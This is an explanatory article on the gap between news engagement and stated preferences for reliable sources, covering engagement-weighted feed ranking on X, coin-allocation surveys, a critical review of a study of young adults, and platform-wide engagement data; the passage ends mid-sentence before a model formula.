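# Engagement and stated preferences in the choice of news sources, and what the gap means for feed ranking

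## Clicks, stated preferences and source quality

Social media platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok decide which posts each user sees and in what order. Most rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning the recorded actions a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, sharing and commenting. They rank news the same way as everything else. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of online news, cites a survey of roughly 100,000 people in 48 markets, in which 54% had used social or video networks for news in the previous week, slightly more than had used television or news organisations' own sites.

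Many people say they want news from reliable outlets, yet click, like and share material from unreliable ones about as much, or more. In economics, a stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they do, which here means from their engagement. The gap between the two is any difference in how they order news sources or in the share they give to each. It matters because a platform can order posts by predicted or past engagement (engagement-based ranking) or by what users say they want to see (stated-preference ranking).

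### How a feed scores a post

X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented, because the company published its recommendation code in 2023 and again in 2026. When a user opens the main timeline, the system gathers candidate posts, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of many possible actions on each post. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) traces what happens next: the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols, for user $u$, post $p$ and actions $k$,

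$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k \mid u,p).$$

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score on these three actions is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A second post has a 20% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so its score is about 0.144. The first post ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it.

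In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. With that one change, the scores in the example become 0.120 and 0.135, so the second post ranks first. The order changes because the company values replies less, even though nothing about the user has changed.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, reports that copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so this doesn't mean that one copied link equals 40 likes. People copy links so rarely that the prediction needs a large multiplier to have much effect on the score.

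Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that most major platforms, like X, use this standard kind of engagement prediction and often adjust the weights.

No term in the sum measures the reliability of the outlet behind a post. X's formula has negative terms for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, but these are also user actions. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and neither adjustment concerns reliability. A trustworthy outlet scores higher only to the extent that its trustworthiness changes what people do.

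A formula like this treats engagement as a revealed preference. Economists routinely reason this way about purchases. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Ranking by predicted actions applies the same reasoning to posts. Capozza and colleagues explain that if clicks represent what users want, maximising clicks also maximises users' welfare. But even a platform that sincerely tries to please its users will misread them if they click in the moment on things that they would not choose for the longer run.

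### What a click measures

Clicks are useful evidence because they record what people did, with no interviewer to impress. Platforms get them from every user, on every post, within seconds. A reader who opens every story about local elections and skips every story about celebrities has revealed something true about their interests, and the platform can use it to save them a good deal of searching.

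Liking one post doesn't stop a user from liking the next, whereas a shopper who buys tea has less money left for coffee. Clicks therefore separate things a person finds worth a glance from things they don't, but they poorly distinguish something the person mildly enjoys from something they value a great deal, since both get one click.

Reading time is scarcer than clicks, but it is flawed as a signal in a different way. Narayanan warned that optimising for what people pause over amplifies content they can't help staring at, even if they would never deliberately share it.

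Paying for news also reveals preferences, and it requires more of readers than clicking does. Capozza and colleagues describe a study that used quasi-random variation in when readers of a news site ran into its paywall. Readers were highly willing to pay for "hard" news such as local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. This suggests that the problem lies less in using behaviour to infer what readers want than in choosing a behaviour that requires almost no sacrifice.

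A click also depends on where a post sits and what surrounds it, and D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*. They recruited 370 people in the United States and gave each four tasks, on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. In each task, the participant saw a scrollable list of ten articles about the same event and picked one to click. The articles came from different outlets, two from each of five political positions between far left and far right. Participants could see the headline and a rough political label (left, centre or right), but not the outlet's name.

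The researchers shuffled the order of the articles for every participant. For the 204 people who took part in September 2026, they also attached like and share counts to the articles at random. An earlier group of 166, in March, saw no counts.

If position made no difference, each place in the list would get about 10% of the clicks. The top place got 17.8% and the bottom place 7.8%. Displayed popularity made a larger difference, with 21% of clicks going to the articles with the highest like counts and 7.2% to those with the lowest. Both the positions and the like counts were random, so the articles at the top were on average no better than those at the bottom.

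To compare the influences, D'Ignazi and colleagues fitted a choice model. The probability that a reader with political stance $s_u$ clicks article $n$ is

$$P(n)=\frac{e^{U_n}}{\sum_m e^{U_m}},\qquad U_n=\alpha_{s_u,s_n}+\beta(10-r_n)+\gamma\ln e_n .$$

Here $\alpha$ captures how much readers of one stance favour articles of another, $r_n$ is the article's position (1 at the top) and $e_n$ is the count it displays. In the fitted model, swapping the top and bottom articles raises the predicted chance of a click on the one that started at the bottom from 3.5–7.7% to 9.2–18.9% (these ranges cover the middle half of the lists). Swapping the lowest and highest counts instead raises the predicted chance of a click on the article that had the lowest count from 3.9–8.4% to 12.5–24.4%. Counts alone predicted clicks not used in fitting better than political stance alone or position alone, though all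 three together did best.

Some features of the design limit how well these results generalize. The researchers exaggerated the differences in like counts so that participants would notice them, and a feed whose posts have similar counts may show a weaker effect. They also hid the outlet's name, so participants could not base their choice on trust in the source. Participants had to pick exactly one article, which users of a real feed never have to do. The effect of position was clear in the pooled data but not statistically significant for the climate articles.

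Still, the result suggests that inferring users' tastes from their clicks is partly circular. In a live feed, predicted engagement determines a post's position and past engagement determines its like count. A click on the top post is therefore partly a result of the platform's earlier decision to put it there, but a ranking model that learns from the click treats all of it as new evidence about the user. A platform could correct for some of this by shuffling a small part of its feeds, as the experiment did.

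How a story is presented also affects whether people click on it. In headline experiments that Capozza and colleagues review, each additional negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3%. Yet when researchers gave people a news app that could rewrite any story on request, by far the most popular option was a version with the opinion removed, and almost nobody asked for a more negative one. Alarm, anger and curiosity can all lead readers to click on the kinds of stories they would never request. They can also prompt replies, including angry corrections. Of the three actions in the worked example above, X gives replies the largest weight.

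### Asking people instead

The simplest way to elicit a stated preference is an item rating, in which users answer a short survey under a post about whether they want to see more like it or how many stars it deserves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, summarise the known difficulties: users can't rate every post they see, rating is tiring, and a rating of one post is a poor predictor of the next. Ratings also share a fault with clicks, because a generous user can give every post five stars.

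Direct questions can cover a person's whole feed. A researcher can ask how much accurate or divisive news someone wants. A more exact question asks for their bliss point, the average reliability and political slant that they would like their news to have. The researcher can then compare it with the person's news portfolio, the set of news outlets that they follow on a platform. However, few people will say in a survey that they want more divisive content, even if they enjoy it. Answers also change with the wording of the question, and they usually show only the order of someone's preferences. If someone rates accuracy 5 and entertainment 4, they want more accuracy than entertainment, but the ratings don't show how much more.

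Budget allocation measures how much of each option a person wants. The person divides a fixed number of coins or points among the options. A coin given to one source can't go to another, so the answer is a set of shares.

The method comes from the economics of public services. People don't buy clean rivers or national defence individually, so economists have no purchases to observe and have to ask people what they want. Felix Schläpfer's *Stated preferences for public services* (2017) sorts the ways of asking into eleven approaches, including budget allocation surveys, according to how they differ from a public referendum. Schläpfer finds no approach that is best overall. Each balances the amount of information it yields against the need for questions that people can manage, find credible and have a reason to answer honestly.

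A New Zealand study suggests what difference it makes to enforce the constraint. *Environmental Budget Allocation* (Kerr, Cullen and Hughey, 2003) reports a postal survey that 836 people returned. One question listed eleven environmental items, from pest control to wetlands, and asked whether the government should spend more or less on each. The instructions said that the total could not change, but the form did not enforce this. On average, respondents wanted more spending on all eleven.

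Another question gave respondents the government's actual spending in six areas, $30 billion in all, and asked them to divide the same sum again. The researchers kept only the answers that added up, which came from 564 of the 836 respondents, and the third they excluded was probably not random. This time people made cuts, moving an average of $2.8 billion from pensions and income support to health, education, defence, crime prevention and the environment. The two questions covered different items, which may explain some of the contrast.

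When Kim and colleagues applied the idea to news feeds, they asked young adults to divide ten coins among eight posts. With a fixed budget, nobody can give every post the maximum, which corrects the fault of unlimited clicks. The method also removes the influence of position and popularity if the researcher shuffles the posts and hides the like counts, but it introduces other faults.

One is that the coins are usually hypothetical, so a person who puts nine of them on a serious newspaper doesn't have to read it. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, point to growing evidence that it can disappear when respondents believe their answers might have consequences. Their own exercise had Dutch citizens divide €700 million among flood protection and other projects for the ministry responsible. By the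 same logic, coins that really changed the mix of a person's feed should produce more honest answers than coins in a one-off survey.

The other familiar worry is social desirability. A budget stops people from rating everything highly, but they can still spend it all on whatever makes them look responsible. Researchers can reduce this bias by showing ordinary posts without labels such as "misinformation". The mix of options can also bias the result. If six of eight options are reliable sources, someone who spreads coins evenly will give three quarters of them to reliable sources.

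A deeper objection is that the two measures may capture people in different roles. Mouter and colleagues retell the case of California, where voters overwhelmingly backed a ban on battery-farmed eggs when those were the most popular eggs in the state's shops. The same people voted as citizens against the eggs they bought as shoppers. People probably describe their ideal news feed as citizens, but act more like shoppers when they scroll through a feed at eleven at night. On this view, both measures reflect real preferences, and better measurement would not close the gap.

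Kim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to establish people's "true" preferences. They argue only that an answer given with time to reflect comes closer to those preferences than a click does. This is plausible for a choice such as which outlets to have in one's feed over the coming year, but less clearly so for what a tired person would enjoy tonight.

Surveys cost money, reach a small, self-selected group of users and produce results slowly, while platforms collect clicks constantly and for free. Platforms therefore have far more click data than survey data, although clicks are easier to misread.

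### Three claims about the gap

Suppose a reader sees eight posts, four from reliable outlets and four from unreliable ones, and clicks on all eight. The same reader then divides ten coins between the two kinds of outlet and gives nine to the reliable ones. There is a large gap between the even split of clicks and the nine-to-one split of coins, even though the clicks don't favour the unreliable outlets.

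A single, steady set of tastes can explain both this reader's clicks and how they divide their coins, so they need not be weak-willed or hypocritical. Suppose they value a reliable post at 9 and an unreliable one at 1, and clicking takes almost no effort. They will click on both kinds, because both are worth the effort, but put most of their coins on the reliable kind, because they value it more.

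In the table this person is reader A, next to three other invented readers.

| Reader | Clicks on reliable posts | Clicks on unreliable posts | Coins to reliable | Coins to unreliable | Gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | Yes, and the order reverses |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| D | 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 | Yes, in shares only |

Discussions of news quality often run together three claims that these readers keep apart.

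The claim that people engage more with low-quality news is only about behaviour. It fits both readers B and C, and platform records can be used to test it without surveying users. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, reported on one such test, an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms. The headline calls the pattern a "preference", which relies on the revealed-preference inference that people want what they engage with. Engagement records can't be used to distinguish reader B, who wants something better, from reader C, who is getting what they ask for.

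"People engage equally with both" is also about behaviour, and it fits reader A. It contradicts the claim that people engage more with low-quality sources if the two claims refer to the same action on the same platform, but one could be true of clicks and the other of shares. Researchers therefore have to state which action they counted. They also need enough data, because finding no clear difference in a small sample does not show that engagement is equal.

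The claim about the gap is that engagement orders sources differently from what people say they want. Testing it requires both measures, ideally from the same people. Kim and colleagues collected both and found a preference for high-quality sources in the coins but not in engagement. When the two measures give different shares but the same order, as with reader D, the claim holds only in a weaker form.

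Switching to stated-preference ranking would raise the reliable share of reader A's feed from half to nine tenths, but would leave reader C's mix of sources unchanged. Evidence that low-quality posts get more likes does not show which of these readers is typical.

### Rating the source

All of these comparisons rely on a measure of source quality, which in this field means an outlet's reliability as judged by experts or a rating service. The best-known service is NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets from 0 to 100. Researchers often use these scores to split outlets into two groups. Kim and colleagues counted an outlet as trustworthy if it scored 60 or above, which included the *New York Times*, CNN and Fox News but excluded Breitbart, Daily Kos and Dan Bongino. This cutoff is easy to use, but it puts outlets scoring 59 and 61 in different groups and treats a 61 the same as a 100.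 Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, and Kim and colleagues did so for part of their analysis.

Other researchers pool ratings from several services or panels of experts into a single score per outlet. Pooling reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that the raters share. A critic who thinks professional fact-checkers as a group favour one side of politics will therefore not find a pooled score more persuasive.

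Readers see individual articles, but rating outlets covers more of what they see. Fact-checkers review a small fraction of what appears online, usually after most of its readers have seen it. An outlet's score applies to everything the outlet publishes, as soon as it is published.

The drawback of rating outlets is that a single number represents thousands of different articles. One study that Capozza and colleagues cite measured the political slant of nearly all the hard news that the 100 most-visited US outlets published online in 2019. About 33% of the variation was between outlets, and the other 67% was between articles within the same outlet. Reliability may well vary less within an outlet than slant does, but the result is a reason not to treat an outlet's articles as uniform.

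Studies of the gap that rely on outlet scores therefore misclassify some posts. A careless health story in a respected paper counts as high quality, while an accurate match report on a poorly rated site counts as low quality, and so does every click on it. Outlet scores will overstate how much bad material people read if they mostly pick the better articles from bad outlets, and understate it if they pick the worst articles from good ones.

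Checking articles one at a time would not fully solve this, because a story can mislead without being false. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccine-sceptical content not flagged as misinformation had 46 times the total effect of flagged content on people's intention to get vaccinated, because so many more people saw the unflagged content. Such a story would count as high quality under an outlet rating whenever a reliable outlet published it.

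## The experiment that compared engagement with allocated coins

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia measured engagement and budget allocations in the same people. They recruited social media users aged 18 to 24 in the United States through Prolific, a paid research website. Participants took a survey with two short tasks, one measuring engagement and the other measuring how they allocated coins, and 20 of them later built a news feed by hand in an interview. In the survey, participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage significantly more with the high-quality sources. The feeds they built in the interviews resembled an engagement-ordered feed less than random feeds did.

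### One minute of scrolling, then ten coins

For the engagement task, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, with a timer on the screen. The instructions were to engage instinctively, as they would on social media, and to scroll past anything that didn't catch their attention. Kim and colleagues chose one minute because earlier research had found that Facebook users view three posts in about 20 seconds, which comes to 53 seconds for eight posts. They counted all types of engagement together for each person.

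Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they would like to see similar content in their ideal feed. They had to spend all ten. Both feeds had the same make-up:

| Contrast | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | One from an outlet that NewsGuard scores 60 or above | One from an outlet that scores below 60 |
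| Truthfulness | One from a fact-checker, such as PolitiFact | One from a conspiracy source, such as Truth Theory |
| Partisanship | Two non-political science posts, from sources such as *Nature* | One pro-Democrat and one pro-Republican post from hyper-partisan sources |

The high-quality and low-quality posts differ in topic as well as in the reliability of their outlets. Half of the high-quality posts are about science, and half of the low-quality ones are about partisan politics. Someone who is merely tired of politics would put coins on the science posts and appear to care about reliable sources. One participant later reported giving coins to "science ones or mainstream news", which fits either motive. The coin allocations therefore don't distinguish a preference for reliable outlets from a preference for certain topics.

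The engagement result is harder to interpret because the sample was small and showed no difference. Kim and colleagues used Welch's t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages. With 20 people in each group, a difference must be about nine tenths of a standard deviation, which is large, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Participants may well have had a modest preference for engaging with reliable sources that the survey was too small to detect.

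Welch's test also assumes that the two sets of numbers are independent, but the same people supplied both. The coin totals are completely dependent, since anyone who gives seven coins to high-quality posts gives the other three to the rest. If the researchers compared each person's two totals, the t-value is too large by a factor of about 1.4. A strong preference would still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but a borderline one might not be.

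A more direct test would measure the gap for each participant and check whether the average exceeds zero. For example, if a participant makes five engagements, three of them with high-quality posts, and gives high-quality sources nine of the ten coins, the shares are 60% and 90%, and the gap is 30 percentage points. Kim and colleagues instead tested engagement and coins separately, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ.

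Even if the gap is real, the survey can't show what caused it, because the two tasks differed in several ways. The engagement task had a timer and an instruction to act on instinct, while the coin task had a question about an ideal feed. Participants could also engage with as many posts as they liked but had only ten coins, and that difference alone could produce a gap, as it did for reader A in the earlier table. Repeating the engagement task with a limit of three likes would help separate these explanations. If participants gave most of their likes to reliable sources, the lack of a limit would account for much of the original gap, but if they still split them evenly, haste would be a better explanation.

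The posts also differed between the tasks, and most types had only one post. A gap could therefore appear without any change in preferences if the first feed had a dull story from a reliable outlet and the second had a lively one.

The survey can't show how often young adults consume low-quality content in daily life, because that depends on what their real feeds contain. The researchers chose half of the survey's posts from low-quality sources, so even someone who engaged at random would have directed half of their engagement to those sources. University of Maryland's *New Findings on Stated vs Revealed Preferences in Social Media*, an announcement from the researchers' own group, therefore goes further than the survey supports when it describes the study as demonstrating that young adults frequently consume low-quality content.

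### Counting the people with a gap

Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people whose engagement didn't match how they allocated their coins. They counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave that category one coin or none in the second. Of 38 eligible people, 34 showed a gap, and 20 of those made up the final sample.

The gap looks nearly universal, at 34 in 38 (89%). How much this rate means depends on what counts as a category, and the paper's description can be read in two ways.

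On one reading, all low-quality news counts as a single category, so a person shows a gap only if they give at most one coin to the four low-quality posts combined and at least nine to the others. It would be striking if 34 of 38 people did that and still engaged with low-quality posts.

On the other reading, each type of post is its own category, so conspiracy posts are one category and pro-Republican posts another. Under that rule, people can very easily show a gap. Ten coins don't divide equally among eight posts, so the most even split gives two coins to two posts and one coin to each of the other six. A person with no preference who splits the coins this way gives just one coin to at least two of the four low-quality types. If they engaged with a post of one of those types in the first task, they count as having a gap.

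To see how often this would happen, suppose that such a person places the two spare coins at random and also engages with posts at random. Their chance of showing a gap then depends only on how many posts they engage with:

| Posts engaged with, out of eight | Chance of counting as having a gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 91% |

People with no preferences who each engaged with four posts would therefore produce about the rate that Kim and colleagues observed. The rule would even count many people who prefer low-quality sources as wanting to avoid low-quality news. Someone who engages with all four low-quality posts is counted unless they give each of those types at least two coins, or eight of the ten in total, so a person who gave them seven coins would still be counted.

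The second reading seems more likely. Kim and colleagues describe the coins on a post as a preference for "that specific content type", and it would be surprising if nine in ten young adults put at least nine of their ten coins on fact-checks, science and reputable outlets. All of the interviewees had shown a gap, and one said that social media was for fun and not for news.

This problem affects the headcount but not the coin totals. People with no preference would give about five coins to each side on average, so the rule for counting gaps can't explain why participants as a group favoured high-quality sources. But 34 in 38 shouldn't be used as an estimate of how common the gap is. The rule also counts mismatches in only one direction, so someone who put most of their coins on hyper-partisan pages and then engaged only with science posts would have a large gap but would not be counted.

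Choosing participants for having a gap could also have biased the engagement result, since it removes anyone who engaged only with reliable sources. That bias is probably small, because only four people failed the test. If the 34 who passed averaged two engagements with each kind of source, and the other four made two engagements each, all with high-quality posts, adding those four back would lower the average for low-quality posts from 2.0 to about 1.8. The step from 34 people to 20 is a bigger unknown, because it depended on who was willing to be interviewed for an hour about social media.

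### Building a feed for someone else

In the interviews, which took place over Zoom and paid $40, participants acted as the designers of a recommendation system. Each chose one of three fictional users, or personas, to design for:

- The Activist is a 24-year-old liberal Democrat who often posts about social issues.
- The Free Thinker is an 18-year-old independent who is curious but cautious, and occasionally shares political news from different sources.
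- The Young Conservative is a 21-year-old Republican who regularly posts about conservative values.

Participants described the ideal news feed for their persona and the values that should guide it. Everyone then received the same 15 Facebook posts, none of them from the survey. They thought aloud as they put the posts in order and threw out any they didn't want. Four posts carried tags such as "Your friend liked" to imitate the social cues in a real feed.

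At the end, the interviewer showed them the same inventory in a feed that Kim and colleagues had ordered by the total engagement each post originally received on Facebook. This feed was the same for every participant and persona.

### Measuring how alike two feeds are

Kim and colleagues compared each curated feed with the engagement-ordered one using rank-biased overlap, which scores the similarity of two ranked lists from 0 to 1. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) explains that William Webber and colleagues designed the measure for lists that may differ in length and content and whose top places matter most. It suits feeds because people see the top and may never reach the bottom.

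The calculation starts with the top post of each list, then takes the top two, then the top three, and at each depth finds the share of posts that the lists have in common. The score is a weighted average of those shares. For lists $S$ and $T$, with $S_d$ and $T_d$ standing for their top $d$ posts,

$$\mathrm{RBO}(S,T)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|S_d\cap T_d|}{d}.$$

The number $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021), which uses the same formula, interprets $p$ as the probability of continuing to the next rank. A reader who starts at the top post and continues after each post with probability $p$ sees two posts on average if $p$ is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9.

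In this example, an engagement-ordered feed has four posts, A, B, C and D, and $p$ is 0.5, so the first four depths have weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The table compares several other feeds with this one.

| Feed | Shared at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
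| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 24 possible orders | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.41 |

Swapping the top two posts cuts the score in half, but swapping the bottom two hardly changes it. The last row shows why the researchers needed random feeds for comparison. Any two orderings of the same posts overlap somewhat, so a score means little unless we know what chance would produce. In this example, a score well below 0.41 indicates that one list tends to rank low the posts that the other ranks high.

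The first row scores 0.94 although the two lists are identical, because the sum stops after four posts. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out that a score from a truncated list is a lower bound, since any overlap further down could only raise it. Short lists can therefore score low just because they are short. Participants had removed different numbers of posts, so Kim and colleagues gave the random feeds the average length of the curated ones. This mostly accounts for length, though a few very short feeds could still have lowered the average score of the curated feeds.

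The curated feeds resembled the engagement-ordered feed significantly less than the random feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01). The averages were about two thirds of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = −0.669). If participants had ignored whatever makes posts popular on Facebook, their feeds should have scored about the same as the random ones. Their feeds scored lower, so participants tended to demote or discard the posts that had drawn the most engagement.

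That result covers 20 people, but every score compares against the same engagement ranking of 15 posts. Rank-biased overlap gives most of the weight to the top few places, so two or three popular posts that nearly everyone disliked could have produced much of the difference. Interviewing more people about the same posts would not settle this; that would require several sets of posts, each with its own engagement ranking.

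The ranking is also a poor measure of what the participants would have clicked. It reflects the behaviour of Facebook users of all ages and gives more weight to the most active users, who leave more likes and comments. A page with millions of followers will collect more likes than a small page for an equally appealing post. A real feed would have adjusted to the individual user, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews therefore show a difference between what 20 young adults recommend and what a large number of Facebook users engaged with. Only the survey compares people's stated preferences with their own engagement.

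### What participants put at the top

Kim and colleagues also measured the credibility of the sources at the top of each feed. For every depth, they averaged the NewsGuard scores of the posts down to that point. If the top three posts come from outlets scoring 100, 80 and 30, for example, the feed scores 70 at depth three. They repeated this with credibility ratings from a second service, Media Bias/Fact Check.

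On both measures, the curated feeds had much more reliable sources near the top than the engagement-ordered feed. The difference necessarily shrank further down, because the feeds drew on the same small pool of posts. This fits the survey result, and the measure here is outlet reliability alone, whereas a mixture of science and partisanship complicates the coin results.

The engagement-ordered feed leaned right and the curated feeds leaned left, in line with the participants' own politics. Yet the two kinds of feed had similar cross-cutting exposure, a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly a feed mixes the two political sides. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an experiment on Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, found that such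 ranking might reinforce them.

The way people state their preferences may explain part of the disagreement. Participants who arrange a whole feed can balance it, as one did by putting "Fox News and CNN next to each other", while someone who judges posts one at a time can't ask for a mixture. But the interviews also made balance easy, because the researchers had deliberately stocked the inventory with posts from both sides and 30% of the interviewees were independents. A person whose real feed contains only one side would have no posts from the other side to balance it with.

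Participants mostly described the ideal feed in terms of balance and accuracy. Eleven people mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, nine wanted informative or educational posts, seven mentioned relevance and five entertainment. Others wanted to keep out content that was inflammatory or needlessly negative. These aims sometimes conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. Another would include some entertainment as long as "the facts come first", and a third allowed it until people began trading insults.

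The interviewers may have influenced these counts. Their script included a discussion of "relevance, diversity, trustworthiness, educational value" with participants before the sorting began, and these correspond to four of the six values that the researchers later identified in the transcripts. Entertainment was not in the script, and the fewest people mentioned it. People who had just spent ten minutes talking about trustworthiness were also more likely to sort posts by it.

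When participants saw the engagement-ordered feed, most preferred their own. One called the engagement-ordered feed a "war zone", and another thought it was mainly about shock and entertainment. Participants knew which feed they had built, so their preference is weak evidence that they would be happier using it. They also found the engagement-ordered feed one-sided, although by the researchers' measure it was about as politically mixed as theirs. Perhaps they noticed the tone of the top posts more than the balance of the whole list, or expected an engagement-driven feed to be biased.

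Asked why the two feeds differed, participants suggested that controversy attracts engagement, that platforms profit from it, and that a minority of very active users has too much influence on which posts rank highest. These are reasonable theories about platforms, but they don't explain why the participants themselves engaged with low-quality posts in the survey's mock feed, which had no advertisers and no other users. One participant's response comes closer to an explanation. This person recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then receiving many similar ones, though they hadn't meant the like as a request for more. The platform had treated a reaction to one post as a lasting preference.

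### Whose preferences the curated feeds express

A participant who builds a feed for the Activist or the Young Conservative is not saying what they want in their own feed. Kim and colleagues intended this, because they wanted judgements about what should guide a news feed and expected people to speak more freely about someone else's feed than about their own. In the survey, where people did answer for themselves, the researchers guarded against social desirability bias by avoiding labels such as "divisive content".

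Leaving out the labels probably helped, but participants could still recognise many of the sources and tell that choosing *Nature* looks better than choosing a conspiracy page. Choosing for a persona removed the pressure to make one's own habits look good, but added pressure to be a responsible guardian of somebody else. One participant rejected a dark post with the words "I don't think they need to deal with something like this". People often make stricter choices for others than for themselves, so a feed designed for someone else may contain less entertainment than its designer would want. Kim and colleagues concede that the personas may have taken participants further from how they think about their own feeds.

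Their main defence of both tasks is that participants had time to reflect. This is a fair argument for the coins. But besides extra time, the interviews also included a fictional user, a designer's role and a conversation about values, so the effect of reflection alone is impossible to isolate. A stronger test would change the feeds people actually use. On the project page *Dissertation*, Kim describes randomized trials of an algorithm that re-ranks posts according to the values users express.

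Kim and colleagues checked whether the two tasks agreed. They used each participant's coins to rank content types, then compared this ranking with the feed that participant had built. The coin ranking was closer to the curated feed than to the engagement-ordered one. They also asked 14 of the 20 interviewees to reconstruct how they had allocated their coins, and these participants consistently said they had followed their values rather than their immediate reactions.

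This suggests that people did not allocate the coins at random and that they held similar views in both tasks, even though one task concerned their own feed and the other a persona's. It can't show that those views are what people really want, because both tasks elicit considered opinions. Someone who overstated their taste for serious news in the survey could do so again in the interview. People's later accounts of their own reasoning are also not very strong evidence, particularly when the listeners are the researchers who designed the task.

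Ranking the posts by coins also always produces ties, because a participant dividing ten coins among eight posts can use at most five different amounts (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4). Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that rank-biased overlap scores can change substantially depending on whether one breaks ties arbitrarily or accounts for them properly. The result of the check may therefore depend partly on how the researchers ordered posts with equal numbers of coins.

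### The four who rebuilt an engagement-style feed

Four of the 20 interviewees produced feeds much like the one ordered by engagement, for two quite different reasons.

Two participants did this on purpose. One, a political independent, reasoned as a company would and tried to keep people on the site for as long as possible. The other, a Republican, wanted to draw the user in with something unusual. Both took the role of designer literally, so their feeds show how they think platforms work, and perhaps little about what they would like to see. The same doubt applies in the other direction to participants who took the role to mean looking after the user.

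The other two, also Republicans, wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know US politics or its news outlets well enough to build them, so they unintentionally chose controversial, attention-grabbing posts. Without the interviews, the researchers would have wrongly concluded from the finished feeds that these two people cared little about reliability. Coin allocations could be misleading in the same way, since a person who can't tell which outlets are reliable may put coins on the wrong posts. Kim and colleagues argue that a system based on stated preferences should therefore help users find content that matches their values, rather than leave all the sorting to them.

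## What records from real platforms show about news quality and choice

Kim and colleagues' survey was too small to detect a modest difference in how much people engage with reliable and unreliable sources. Platform records cover millions of posts, enough to detect very small differences, and they capture ordinary use instead of one minute with a mock feed. But they rarely include what the same people said they wanted to see.

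### Likes and reshares on seven platforms

For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected almost 11 million posts that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They date from January 2024, except on GETTR and LinkedIn, where the researchers covered a longer period because there were few posts. Engagement here means likes plus reshares.

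They measured source quality with a list of 11,520 sites, which combines six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics into one score between 0 and 1 for each site. Rounded to the nearest quarter, InfoWars scores 0, Breitbart 0.25, Fox News 0.5, the *New York Times* 0.75 and the BBC 1.

Mosleh and colleagues compared posts by the same person and found that those linking to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more engagement than those linking to the highest-quality sites. Lower-quality links had an advantage on all seven platforms they studied.

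High-quality news still received far more engagement in total, because people post it far more often. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports that, on a typical day, about 10% of Bluesky posts linked to high-credibility sites and 0.08% to low-credibility sites, a ratio of 125 to 1. If each low-credibility link drew 7% more engagement than a high-credibility one, high-credibility links would still get about 117 times as much in total. Unreliable news can therefore do better per post while most of the news people share and like is reliable.

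### Comparing posts by the same person

Posters differ enormously in how many people they reach, so a simple average over all posts can be badly misleading. In this invented example, two people each get 7% more engagement when they link to a low-quality site:

| Poster | High-quality links | Engagement per link | Low-quality links | Engagement per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 9 | 100 | 1 | 107 |
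| Obscure | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10.7 |
| Both together | 10 | 91 | 10 | 20.3 |

The combined averages make high-quality links look more than four times as engaging as low-quality ones, but only because the well-known poster shares most of them. If that poster preferred low-quality sites, low-quality links would wrongly look more engaging.

Mosleh and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every poster a separate baseline. For a post $p$ by person $i$, with engagement $E_{ip}$ and source quality $Q_{ip}$, their model for each platform is

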